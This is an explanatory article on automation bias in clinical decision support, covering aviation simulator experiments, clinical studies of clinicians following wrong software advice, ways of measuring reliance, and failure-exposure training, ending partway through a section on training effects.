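# Automation bias in clinical decision support and how pilot simulator training could address it

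## What are automation bias and clinical decision support?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists working with NASA studied it in pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Clinicians now work with software that warns about prescriptions, reads scans, estimates which patients will get worse and, lately, answers clinical questions in prose. Airlines prepare pilots for automation failures by practicing them in a simulator, and some writers on patient safety want similar training for clinicians.

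A medication error at a Canadian hospital illustrates the bias. A patient came in with new seizures, and the handwritten order was for 300 mg of Dilantin, a brand of the anticonvulsant phenytoin. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), a member of the pharmacy staff typed the letters DIL into the pharmacy computer, was interrupted, and then ordered 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug. A nurse on the ward had copied the order correctly onto the patient's medication record. Another nurse, fetching the evening's drugs from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet, saw that the record and the cabinet's screen disagreed, and followed the screen. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient had markedly low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*.

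The nurse did not lack information. The right answer was on the medication record, and the screen won anyway.

### The software

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice. The dispensing cabinet is a borderline case because its screen only shows what somebody typed. Most of the research is on systems whose output is closer to an opinion, and there are four main kinds.

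- Alerts interrupt a clinician at work, for instance with a warning that a new drug clashes with one the patient already takes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied the bias in this setting.
- Image and signal readers mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, or print a diagnosis above the tracing of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity.
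- Risk scores turn vital signs and laboratory results into a number, such as the probability that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
- Language models, the AI systems that generate text, such as the one behind ChatGPT, suggest diagnoses and treatments in ordinary sentences. *Black Box Warning*, an article on their use in infectious disease consultation, anticipates errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

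These kinds differ in how easily a clinician can check them. An ECG reading appears next to the tracing it describes, so a physician who can read ECGs can compare the two. A risk score often comes with no visible reasoning. A language model gives reasons, but they may be as wrong as its conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured prose makes the output seem more certain than it should. None of the studies in that review tested this concern directly.

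### The errors and their names

The standard definition of automation bias comes from a 1996 book chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. They described people who treat a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats this wording and gives the two errors that follow from it. The definition describes a way of working, which on most days causes no harm because the machine is right.

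A **commission error** is following machine advice that is wrong. A pilot commits one by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, even though the engine's gauges read normal. In one Swedish region, ECG software reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disorders of heart rhythm, in 988 patients, and 89 of those reports were false. Primary care physicians left 36 of the false readings uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants (drugs that hinder blood clotting) they should not have had. These figures come from *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a retrospective study of patient records. The study cannot show how many of the physicians would have misread the same tracing without the software.

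An **omission error** is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a cockpit, for example, the crew might not notice a pressure gauge drifting into the red because no warning sounds. *Deciding with the machine*, a paper on clinical judgment in nursing, sketches a hospital example in which a novice puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". These errors are probably harder to find afterwards because investigators have no wrong instruction to trace.

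**Complacency** is the habit of checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. A person can have this habit for years before it does any harm. Patient Safety Solutions recounts that the pilots of Asiana Flight 214 apparently believed the automatic throttle was active and would add power if the aircraft slowed. It was not active, and when they realised how low and slow they were, it was too late to abort the landing. In the clinic, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. For example, a busy clinician in that position sees a confident prediction of low cancer risk, for a patient unlike those the system was trained on, and stops considering alternatives.

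Complacency and automation bias overlap, and many writers use the terms loosely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats attention as central to both. It also concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it, which is a problem for attempts to reduce it through training.

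The opposite failing is **under-reliance**, which means rejecting correct machine advice. A crew that has heard many false terrain warnings may ignore a real one. *Deciding with the machine* also describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who look stable to her. After weeks of false positives she dismisses the alerts by reflex, but eventually one of them will be correct. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision making) uses the term "aversion bias" for scepticism towards AI that has performed well in evaluation.

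The goal is **appropriate reliance**, in which a clinician accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, case by case. A physician who starts to doubt every alert will make fewer commission errors but will also reject good advice, so any remedy needs to be tested for both effects.

**Deskilling** is the gradual loss of a skill through letting a machine do the work. A pilot, for example, may fly clumsily by hand after years of relying on the autopilot. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a page from the malpractice insurer MedPro, cites a study of endoscopists who became worse at spotting polyps during colonoscopies after they had grown used to an AI system that detects them. Trainees face a related risk, **never-skilling**, which is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work while they were supposed to be learning it.

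### Misuse and disuse

The literature also still uses an older set of terms that partly overlaps with these. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined *use* as voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions, so it includes automation bias and complacency. *Disuse* is under-reliance, where people neglect or underuse automation. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which Parasuraman and Riley observed can promote both misuse and disuse.

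Their explanation of disuse applies almost unchanged to hospital alerts. False alarms are the usual cause, and designers often produce them by ignoring the base rate, meaning how frequent the condition is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients on a group of wards have sepsis, and that an alert detects 90 percent of them but also goes off for 10 percent of the other patients. It will sound for 9 patients with sepsis and 99 without it, so eleven of every twelve alerts will be false, even though the system's detection and false alarm rates sound respectable. A nurse who learns to ignore the alert is right that it is usually false, but the habit will still harm patients when the alert is correct.

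Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but makes it miss more cases. Staff who have come to assume that no alert means no problem will miss those cases too. Designers cannot eliminate both kinds of error by moving the threshold, so how people respond to an imperfect machine still matters.

### The first experiments

The research began with concern about cockpit automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described how flight computers had taken over calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions, and how air traffic controllers would soon get decision aids too. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed this automation to reduce human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project, Skitka argued that the aids might instead create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it.

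In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers also varied how far pilots had to account for their performance, on the theory that people who must answer for their decisions check more, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to compare the automation with other cues and made fewer errors. This analysis was post hoc, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

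When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that one would expect in such a situation but that had not been there. A pilot who wrongly says he checked may sincerely believe it. The same is presumably true of physicians, which is a reason to distrust studies that simply ask clinicians whether they verify the software's output.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested the research group's assumption that an automated aid makes operators less vigilant. Because people also miss things without automation, the study compared people doing the same task with and without an aid. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever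 their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response.

The eight flights included 100 events. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of them, no prompt for six, and a false directive for the other six. The researchers told the students in advance that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could have checked every event by glancing at the relevant part of the screen.

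| What the aid did | Events | Mean correct, with aid | Mean correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a false directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The figures for the silent and false events are subtractions from the means in Skitka's report.)

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events (3 percent). Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but her own mean implies 59 percent. The aided students made even more commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

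The participants followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. When asked afterwards, they estimated that it was about 82 percent reliable, but it was 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in giving directives. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more of both kinds of error, which is consistent with what the pilots had reported about accountability.

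Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided students by five correct responses. The aid gained them about 11 on the ordinary events and lost them about 6 on the events where it failed. The abstract of the published paper says that the unaided students outperformed the others, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that the gap should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. On these figures, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming that the students behaved the same way with a worse aid, which is doubtful. The calculation also counts every event equally, which a hospital cannot do.

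The experiment is strong evidence that the aid caused the lapses, since nothing else differed between the groups. It is weaker evidence of how professionals would behave. The students had two five-minute practice runs and nothing at stake, while the pilots studied in 1998 had real expertise but no comparison group of the same kind. The students also had a second source of information that was always right, which clinicians seldom have. A physician who doubts a risk score has to rely on an examination and a history that are themselves uncertain, so checking takes longer and is less conclusive. Clinical studies do find the effect, however. Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that erroneous software advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

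### Why medicine looked to aviation

Medicine had already borrowed safety practices from aviation. Surgical teams adopted checklists modeled on those used in cockpits, hospitals set up incident-reporting systems like the one NASA runs for pilots, and operating-room team training drew on courses that teach flight crews to speak up. The Dilantin case came to light through a national incident-reporting system, according to *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016), a notice from ISMP Canada, the country's medication-safety institute.

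The physician Robert Wachter made the comparison for a wider public in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). Its central case involves Brooke Levitt, a San Francisco nurse who had an order to give a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong at your doctor's office* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of checking with the head nurse but decided not to. The boy received a 39-fold overdose. *The Overdose*, a series of excerpts from the book, includes a part titled "Should Hospitals Be More Like Airplanes?", and its blurb says that aviation has faced and solved the problem of alarm fatigue. Even if that is true, aviation has not solved over-reliance on automation, which contributed to the Asiana crash two years before the book appeared.

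Aviation crews practise with failing automation in a simulator before they face it in the air, a method medicine has largely not copied for this purpose. According to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of his advice, Matthew Grissinger of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends a similar approach for hospital staff, called **failure exposure**, in which trainees experience failures of the technology rather than only hear about its limits. The suggested exercises include an important alert that never appears (an absent aid) and a screen that contradicts a correct handwritten order (a wrong aid). The nurse at the dispensing cabinet faced the second situation.

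## Why do people follow a machine that is wrong?

The nurse at the dispensing cabinet and the students in Skitka's flight simulation had the information they needed to reject the machine's output. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains such lapses mainly through attention. Later experiments support much of that account, but some of their results fit it poorly.

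### An account built on attention

People can attend closely to only a few things at a time. A nurse on a drug round reads charts, answers relatives and listens for a monitor, and each takes attention from the others. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People tend to favour the manual tasks because those will not get done otherwise, while the automated task seems to take care of itself. This is sensible up to a point, since hospitals and airlines buy automation partly so that staff can attend to other things.

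How much people check also depends on how much they trust the machine. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) describes two feedback loops. In the positive loop, a correct output raises the user's trust, and a more trusting user puts less effort into checking. If the machine is right again, the skipped check has done no harm, so the user learns that skipping is safe and does it more. In the negative loop, a user who experiences a failure trusts the machine less and goes back to checking. But this correction depends on noticing the failure, which is less likely once the user has stopped checking.

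In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, whether people follow a machine that is wrong depends on the person, the situation and the machine. Clinicians could therefore check the same software's advice less carefully on a busy ward than on a quiet one. Working in a team does not remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although experiments that exposed people to automation failures cast some doubt on that conclusion.

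The psychologist Christopher Wickens has put the attentional part into a simple formula. In Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, four things determine whether someone looks at a display:

attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is the work of moving one's gaze to it. Expectancy is how strongly the person expects to find something happening there, and value is the importance of the task the display serves. Each time a computer's diagnosis proves right, the physician has less reason to expect a surprise in the laboratory results behind it, while looking them up takes just as long. The value of those results may stay high, but Wickens notes that people rarely look at displays that seldom change and lie off to one side, even when they consider them important.

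### Why a reliable machine is harder to supervise

This reasoning implies that improving a machine can make its user worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds. If one output in ten is wrong, the user finds an error every five minutes of checking, on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, finding an error takes more than eight hours. Few people will keep that up with other work waiting, and those who do get almost no practice at recognising an error.

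A machine's first failure is the hardest to handle, according to Wickens, because the user does not expect it. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014) fits this claim. Participants in a process-control simulation lost a diagnostic aid they had been using just as a new fault appeared. Their diagnosis and handling of the fault suffered significantly, but a second failure shortly afterwards made comparatively little difference.

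A more reliable machine can still be safer overall. If software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a physician catches 80 of the errors, 20 reach patients. If a better version is wrong in only 10 cases, but the physician has relaxed and catches only 2, then 8 reach patients. The patients are better off, even though the physician's catch rate has fallen from 80 percent to 20 percent. But it is dangerous to assume that the old catch rate still holds, as a hospital might when it justifies using the software on the grounds that a physician reviews every output.

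Inattention explains only part of automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies and argue that some of the bias lies in how people decide, including a general preference for saving mental effort. A few of the studies found that people followed advice selectively. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants judged whether to end teachers' contracts and were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Inattention would not by itself explain why the name mattered. The participants seem to have accepted advice that fit their existing beliefs.

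### The life-support experiment

At the Berlin Institute of Technology, Reichenbach and colleagues tested the feedback loops with 88 engineering students. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range. When a valve or sensor failed, a red alarm came on, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid offered a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair.

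Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer's log showed which ones each student had opened. Meanwhile, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The participants knew the system well. They had spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven faults without the aid, and had to pass a 45-minute test to take part. The researchers told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it.

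Four groups of 22 students took part. Two groups worked for half an hour and received five correct diagnoses before the aid gave a wrong one. The other two worked for two hours and received 20 correct diagnoses first. One group in each pair had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
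|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Among people who had all heard the same warning, a single earlier failure was associated with a drop of more than three-quarters in commission errors. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. In the simulation, a wrong repair left the alarm red, so a student who had accepted a false diagnosis soon found out. Medicine often cannot provide such quick feedback.

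The numbers are small, however. The researchers' test gives a probability below 0.03 of seeing so large a gap if the earlier failure had made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.049 on the same figures. That is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the result could have missed it if one student had decided differently.

The researchers also measured how much of the necessary data students opened before confirming a correct diagnosis. In the two-hour groups, students without an earlier failure opened 92.0 percent of it, and those with one opened 97.4 percent. The experiment shows that an early failure increased checking and reduced errors, but it does not show that the extra checking caused the reduction. The two-hour groups made almost the same number of errors, three and two. Most of the difference in errors came from the half-hour groups,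 for which the researchers did not report how much data students opened.

The results only partly supported the model's positive loop. Trust rose as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but checking did not decline significantly over the two hours, and students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to err than those who had seen five. Two hours may be too short. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the journal version of this work, acknowledges that these effects usually develop over months and years outside the laboratory.

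After the early failure, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the students' trust, yet they went on checking almost everything even as their trust recovered. Slides from a National Academies event distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is what a person does. The two are often only weakly correlated, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor way to find out whether a course has changed how people work.

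### Three routes to a commission error

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as each student decided, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed. Comparing the answers with the computer's log distinguishes three kinds of error.

Six of the eleven had opened some of the data but not everything they needed to test the diagnosis. This is complacency in the ordinary sense, and it is the error we would expect from the feedback loops. Training against it would have to build a habit of checking that lasts through a long run of correct outputs. It would also have to teach which checks matter, because a physician cannot repeat the entire work-up for every suggestion. Experiencing a failure seems well suited to building the habit, since it shows the learner that skipping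 a check can have bad consequences.

Four students opened every necessary reading but did not take it in and could not report it correctly. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The pilots in the 1998 study made a similar mistake when they remembered cues that had never been there. Among the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

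An earlier Berlin experiment, which Manzey and colleagues report in the same article, suggests that this kind of error can be common. Forty-two students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened all the data they needed to reject it. Of 14 students who faced the same fault without an aid, 13 diagnosed it correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose.

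The timing helps explain what happened. While the aid was right, the students who later missed its error spent about as long on each reading as those who later caught it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "inattentional blindness", in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at. They think it unlikely that these students interpreted the data to suit the aid, given their training and how plainly the data contradicted the aid. The three nitrogen answers leave some doubt, since the students may have seen a normal value because they expected one.

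A rule that tells physicians to open the ECG tracing before accepting the computer's reading would not have helped these students. They followed the equivalent rule, and an audit of the log would have shown that they did. Training would therefore need to make learners use the information, for example by having them say what the tracing should look like if the computer were wrong and then whether it looks like that. An instructor could also stop the simulation, as the researchers did, and ask the learner what the potassium level was.

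Only one student saw the contradiction and discounted it. He could report all the conflicting data but gave no clear reason for following the aid. The nurse at the dispensing cabinet did much the same. More checking would not help in these cases, because the person has already found the problem. Training would have to let people practice resolving such conflicts, teach them how the machine tends to fail, and give them an agreed step to take when its output contradicts other evidence, such as calling the pharmacy.

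One student in a simulation is very little evidence of how common discounting is. It could well be more common in medicine, because a physician's own evidence is often ambiguous enough to explain away, whereas the readings in the life-support system clearly contradicted the false diagnosis.

The evidence is mixed on whether it is safer to let the machine do less of the work. In the earlier Berlin experiment, one version of the aid only gave a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried them out. Of the 14 students in each group, six, seven and five respectively followed the wrong diagnosis, and the differences were not significant. Wickens describes a different result with a simulated robotic arm. Operators whose autopilot steered the arm did better on routine runs than those given only a guidance line, but worse when incorrect coordinates led the arm into a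 table.

### A wrong aid and an absent aid

All of these errors began with a **wrong aid**, a machine that gave false advice. A machine can also fail as an **absent aid**, by giving no advice when the user has come to depend on it. For example, a computer is a wrong aid if it prints "atrial fibrillation" above a normal ECG, and an absent aid if it prints nothing because the software has crashed.

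Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, directly compared the effects of missing and incorrect advice. Participants ran a process-control simulation and got used to an aid that was always right. The aid then failed without warning, either by disappearing or by giving incorrect advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Earlier studies had also compared the two kinds of error, but their participants had not been equally prepared for both, whereas in this experiment both were unexpected.

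While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Participants lost some of these benefits both when the aid was wrong and when it was unavailable, but their accuracy fell much more when it was wrong. Those who lost the aid mostly became slower.

The likely reason is that the two failures leave the user with different problems. A user whose aid has disappeared knows that the question is still open. Answering it takes time, especially for someone out of practice, but nothing steers them toward a particular mistake. When the aid is wrong, the question appears to be answered already. The user has to notice that something is wrong, set the answer aside and then do the diagnosis that the other user started immediately. Along the way, the user can make a commission error by any of the three routes, none of which exists when there is no advice to follow.

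An absent aid does this little harm only if users can notice its absence, as they can when a program crashes. Many clinical systems are silent most of the time, so when no sepsis alert sounds, clinicians can't tell from the silence whether the alert failed or the patient doesn't have sepsis. Skitka's students often missed events that their aid did not announce, though they did even worse when it gave false directives.

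Which kind of error does more harm can also depend on the type of machine. For alarms, Wickens and colleagues point out that earlier research found false alarms more damaging than misses to the way people work with the system. False alarms lead people to rely on the system too little, even when it is right. With a diagnostic aid, the main harm comes from believing the false output.

A course that covers only one kind of failure may leave learners unprepared for the other. Many organisations already rehearse what to do when the computers go down, which teaches people to work without the machine but gives them no practice in doubting it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) found that experience of missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors.

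### Workload, time pressure and fluent wording

If automation bias comes from limited attention, anything that uses up attention should make the bias worse. The evidence is strongest for workload. Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to multitasking, but Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, report that automation bias also occurs in people doing a single task. In their reading, the bias depends on mental load, particularly on how hard it is to verify the machine's output.

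Manzey and colleagues found signs of this in their first experiment. Students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary data when a diagnosis took two readings to verify. They completed 93.1 percent of the check when it took three or four readings, and 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system and observe the effect. These declines were small among well-trained students who had just been warned to check. Both Berlin experiments gave every participant the same side tasks, so neither can show how a heavier workload would have affected checking.

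Time pressure probably increases over-reliance, but not equally in all kinds of work. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, participants looked at a problem alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. Those with less time to make the final decision stayed closer to the suggestion, and those with more time to look beforehand relied more on their own judgment. On spatial reasoning problems, people resisted the AI's suggestions more, even when they were short of time.

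Fluent wording may strengthen the bias, because readers often treat assured prose as a sign of competence, and a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. This remains a supposition. Romeo and Conti describe no experiment that varied the fluency of the advice while keeping its content the same. The closest evidence comes from several studies they reviewed, in which adding an explanation to an AI's output raised people's trust or confidence without making their decisions more accurate. But an explanation adds content as well as words, so those results cannot isolate the effect of style. A direct test would give physicians the same wrong suggestion in assured and in hesitant prose and count how many accepted each version.

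## How is automation bias measured, and what do the numbers mean?

Some physicians who accept a wrong suggestion would have got the case wrong without it, so researchers need something to compare these errors with. They have mainly used three comparisons, and the same behaviour can look much more serious in one than in another.

### Three ways to make the comparison

In the simplest design, every clinician receives advice, some of it wrong. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed each of 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong. Radiologists did about 40 percent better with right advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine did about 38 percent better. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment that makes the same comparison.

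Such a gap shows that the content of the advice affected the diagnoses. The gap could come from wrong advice making diagnoses worse, correct advice improving them, or both. The X-ray study's results cannot separate these effects because everyone in the study received advice.

Comparing wrong advice with no advice isolates the harm done by wrong advice. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, gave 34 senior medical students nine patient scenarios, each with a chest X-ray. Three came with correct findings supposedly from an AI system, three with plausible but false findings, and three with no findings. The students diagnosed 60 percent of cases correctly without advice, 81 percent with correct advice and 49 percent with false advice. False advice therefore lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, although the researchers had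 told them to double-check it. The gap between correct and false advice was 32 points, but 21 of those came from the benefit of correct advice.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, point out a weakness of this design. Checking someone else's answer is a different mental task from working out a diagnosis, so a study that compares diagnoses made with and without advice changes the task as well as the information. This matters more to a psychologist trying to explain the error than to a hospital deciding whether to install the software, since installing it would change both the task and the information.

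The remaining design records a clinician's answer before and after the advice, so it shows which individual answers the advice changed and in which direction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people working with AI advice and found that 20 used this kind of procedure.

Asking people for an answer before they see the computer's advice may itself protect them from bad advice, because they have already studied the case and committed themselves. In practice the computer's reading is often on the screen from the start, so these experiments may understate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts gave their unaided and aided answers two weeks apart. The gap reduces the influence of the first answer, but experts who judge the same image twice will sometimes disagree with themselves,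 so some of the changes would have happened without the AI.

The timing of the first answer also matters. The medical students gave a provisional diagnosis too, but before they had seen the X-ray, so any change between their two answers could have come from the image or from the advice.

### One clinician and 1,000 cases

These designs can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a clinician is right in 80 percent of cases unaided, 95 percent when the software gives correct advice, and 50 percent when it gives wrong advice. Suppose also that the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases.

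Unaided, the clinician gets 800 cases right. With the software, she gets right 855 of the 900 cases with correct advice and 50 of the 100 with wrong advice, for a total of 905. She makes 105 fewer errors overall, yet a study of the same clinician could report any of the following figures.

| What the study reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with wrong advice against right advice | 95% − 50% | 45 points lower |
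| Accuracy with wrong advice against no advice | 80% − 50% | 30 points lower |
| Initially right answers that wrong advice overturned | 30 of 80 | 37.5% |
| Overturned answers as a share of all cases | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |

The last two rows assume that wrong advice never leads the clinician to correct an initially wrong answer. It can, for instance if a strange suggestion makes her look again. If she corrected 5 of her 20 wrong answers this way, she must have changed 35 right answers to wrong ones to end with 50 right.

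The 3 percent figure is low because its denominator is all the cases, including 900 in which the software gave the clinician no wrong advice to follow. It would double if the software were wrong twice as often, even if the clinician behaved as before. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of this kind. They divided the number of correct estimates that changed to incorrect ones after wrong AI advice by the number of all AI-assisted estimates, and got 7 percent. We would learn almost nothing about whether pathologists are more careful than radiologists by comparing that with the 40 percent in the X-ray study.

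Relative risks can also be confusing. Goddard and colleagues estimate that erroneous advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, which is a relative increase. If clinicians are wrong in 20 percent of cases unaided, erroneous advice raises that to about 25 percent. The invented clinician's error rate rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, a relative increase of 150 percent.

### When an imperfect aid still helps

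The same figures show how accurate the software has to be before it does more good than harm. Let *U* be the clinician's accuracy unaided, *R* her accuracy when the advice is right, *W* her accuracy when it is wrong, and *p* the share of cases in which the advice is right. Her overall accuracy with the aid is

*R* × *p* + *W* × (1 − *p*)

The aid breaks even when this equals *U*, which gives

*p* = (*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

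For the invented clinician, this threshold is (80 − 50) / (95 − 50), or two thirds. She benefits from software that is right more than two thirds of the time, even if it is less accurate than she is, because she rejects some of its errors.

With the medical students' results, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of (60 − 49) / (81 − 49), or 34 percent. On this estimate, software could have been wrong in most cases and still helped them. But the estimate is a weak basis for buying software, because each condition had only 102 answers and the 11-point loss amounts to about 11 diagnoses. If the true loss were 22 points, the break-even accuracy would be 51 percent.

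The formula also assumes that the clinician, unaided, is equally accurate on the cases the software gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Experimenters can arrange this by choosing at random which cases receive wrong advice. Real software may fail mostly on unusual cases that clinicians also find hard. Suppose the invented clinician would have been right unaided in only 60 of the 100 cases the software gets wrong. If she still ends up with 50 right, the advice has overturned 10 correct answers instead of 30. The formula can also underestimate the effect, because software sometimes makes mistakes that no clinician would make alone.

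Like the tally for Skitka's students, the formula counts every error equally, so an aid that prevents ten minor errors and causes one death shows a large net benefit.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many common measures do not show whether people relied on the advice when they should have. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement can be high because the AI is usually right, or because the person had already reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice.

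The rate at which people change their answers has a similar limitation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians changed their prescription of fluids or blood-pressure drugs in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestions influenced them, but this rate counts a change toward a dangerous dose the same as a change toward a safe one.

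For advice that is a number, such as a dose or a risk, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A physician who first estimates a risk at 20 percent, sees the software's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved halfway toward the software's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved an average of 54 percent of the way. Neither average measures whether the movement improved the answers.

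Two other measures come closer to appropriate reliance, because they use only the cases in which the clinician and the software disagree and one of them is right:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initially wrong answers that the clinician corrects after right advice. A low value indicates under-reliance.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right answers that she keeps after wrong advice. A low value indicates over-reliance.

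In the 900 cases where the advice is right, the invented clinician gives 180 wrong answers before seeing it and 45 after. If right advice never leads her to abandon a right answer, she has corrected 135 of the 180, so her relative AI reliance is 75 percent. When the advice is wrong, she keeps 50 of her 80 initially right answers, so her relative self-reliance is 62.5 percent.

Even these measures leave out much of what makes an aid useful. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on trust, reliance, acceptance and task performance often fail to capture when AI helps clinicians. For example, a suggestion that a physician rejects could still remind her to order a test.

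### Why suspicion is not enough

Now suppose the clinician takes a course on automation bias. Her accuracy when the advice is wrong rises from 50 to 65 percent. But she also becomes warier of correct advice, and her accuracy in those cases falls from 95 to 93 percent.

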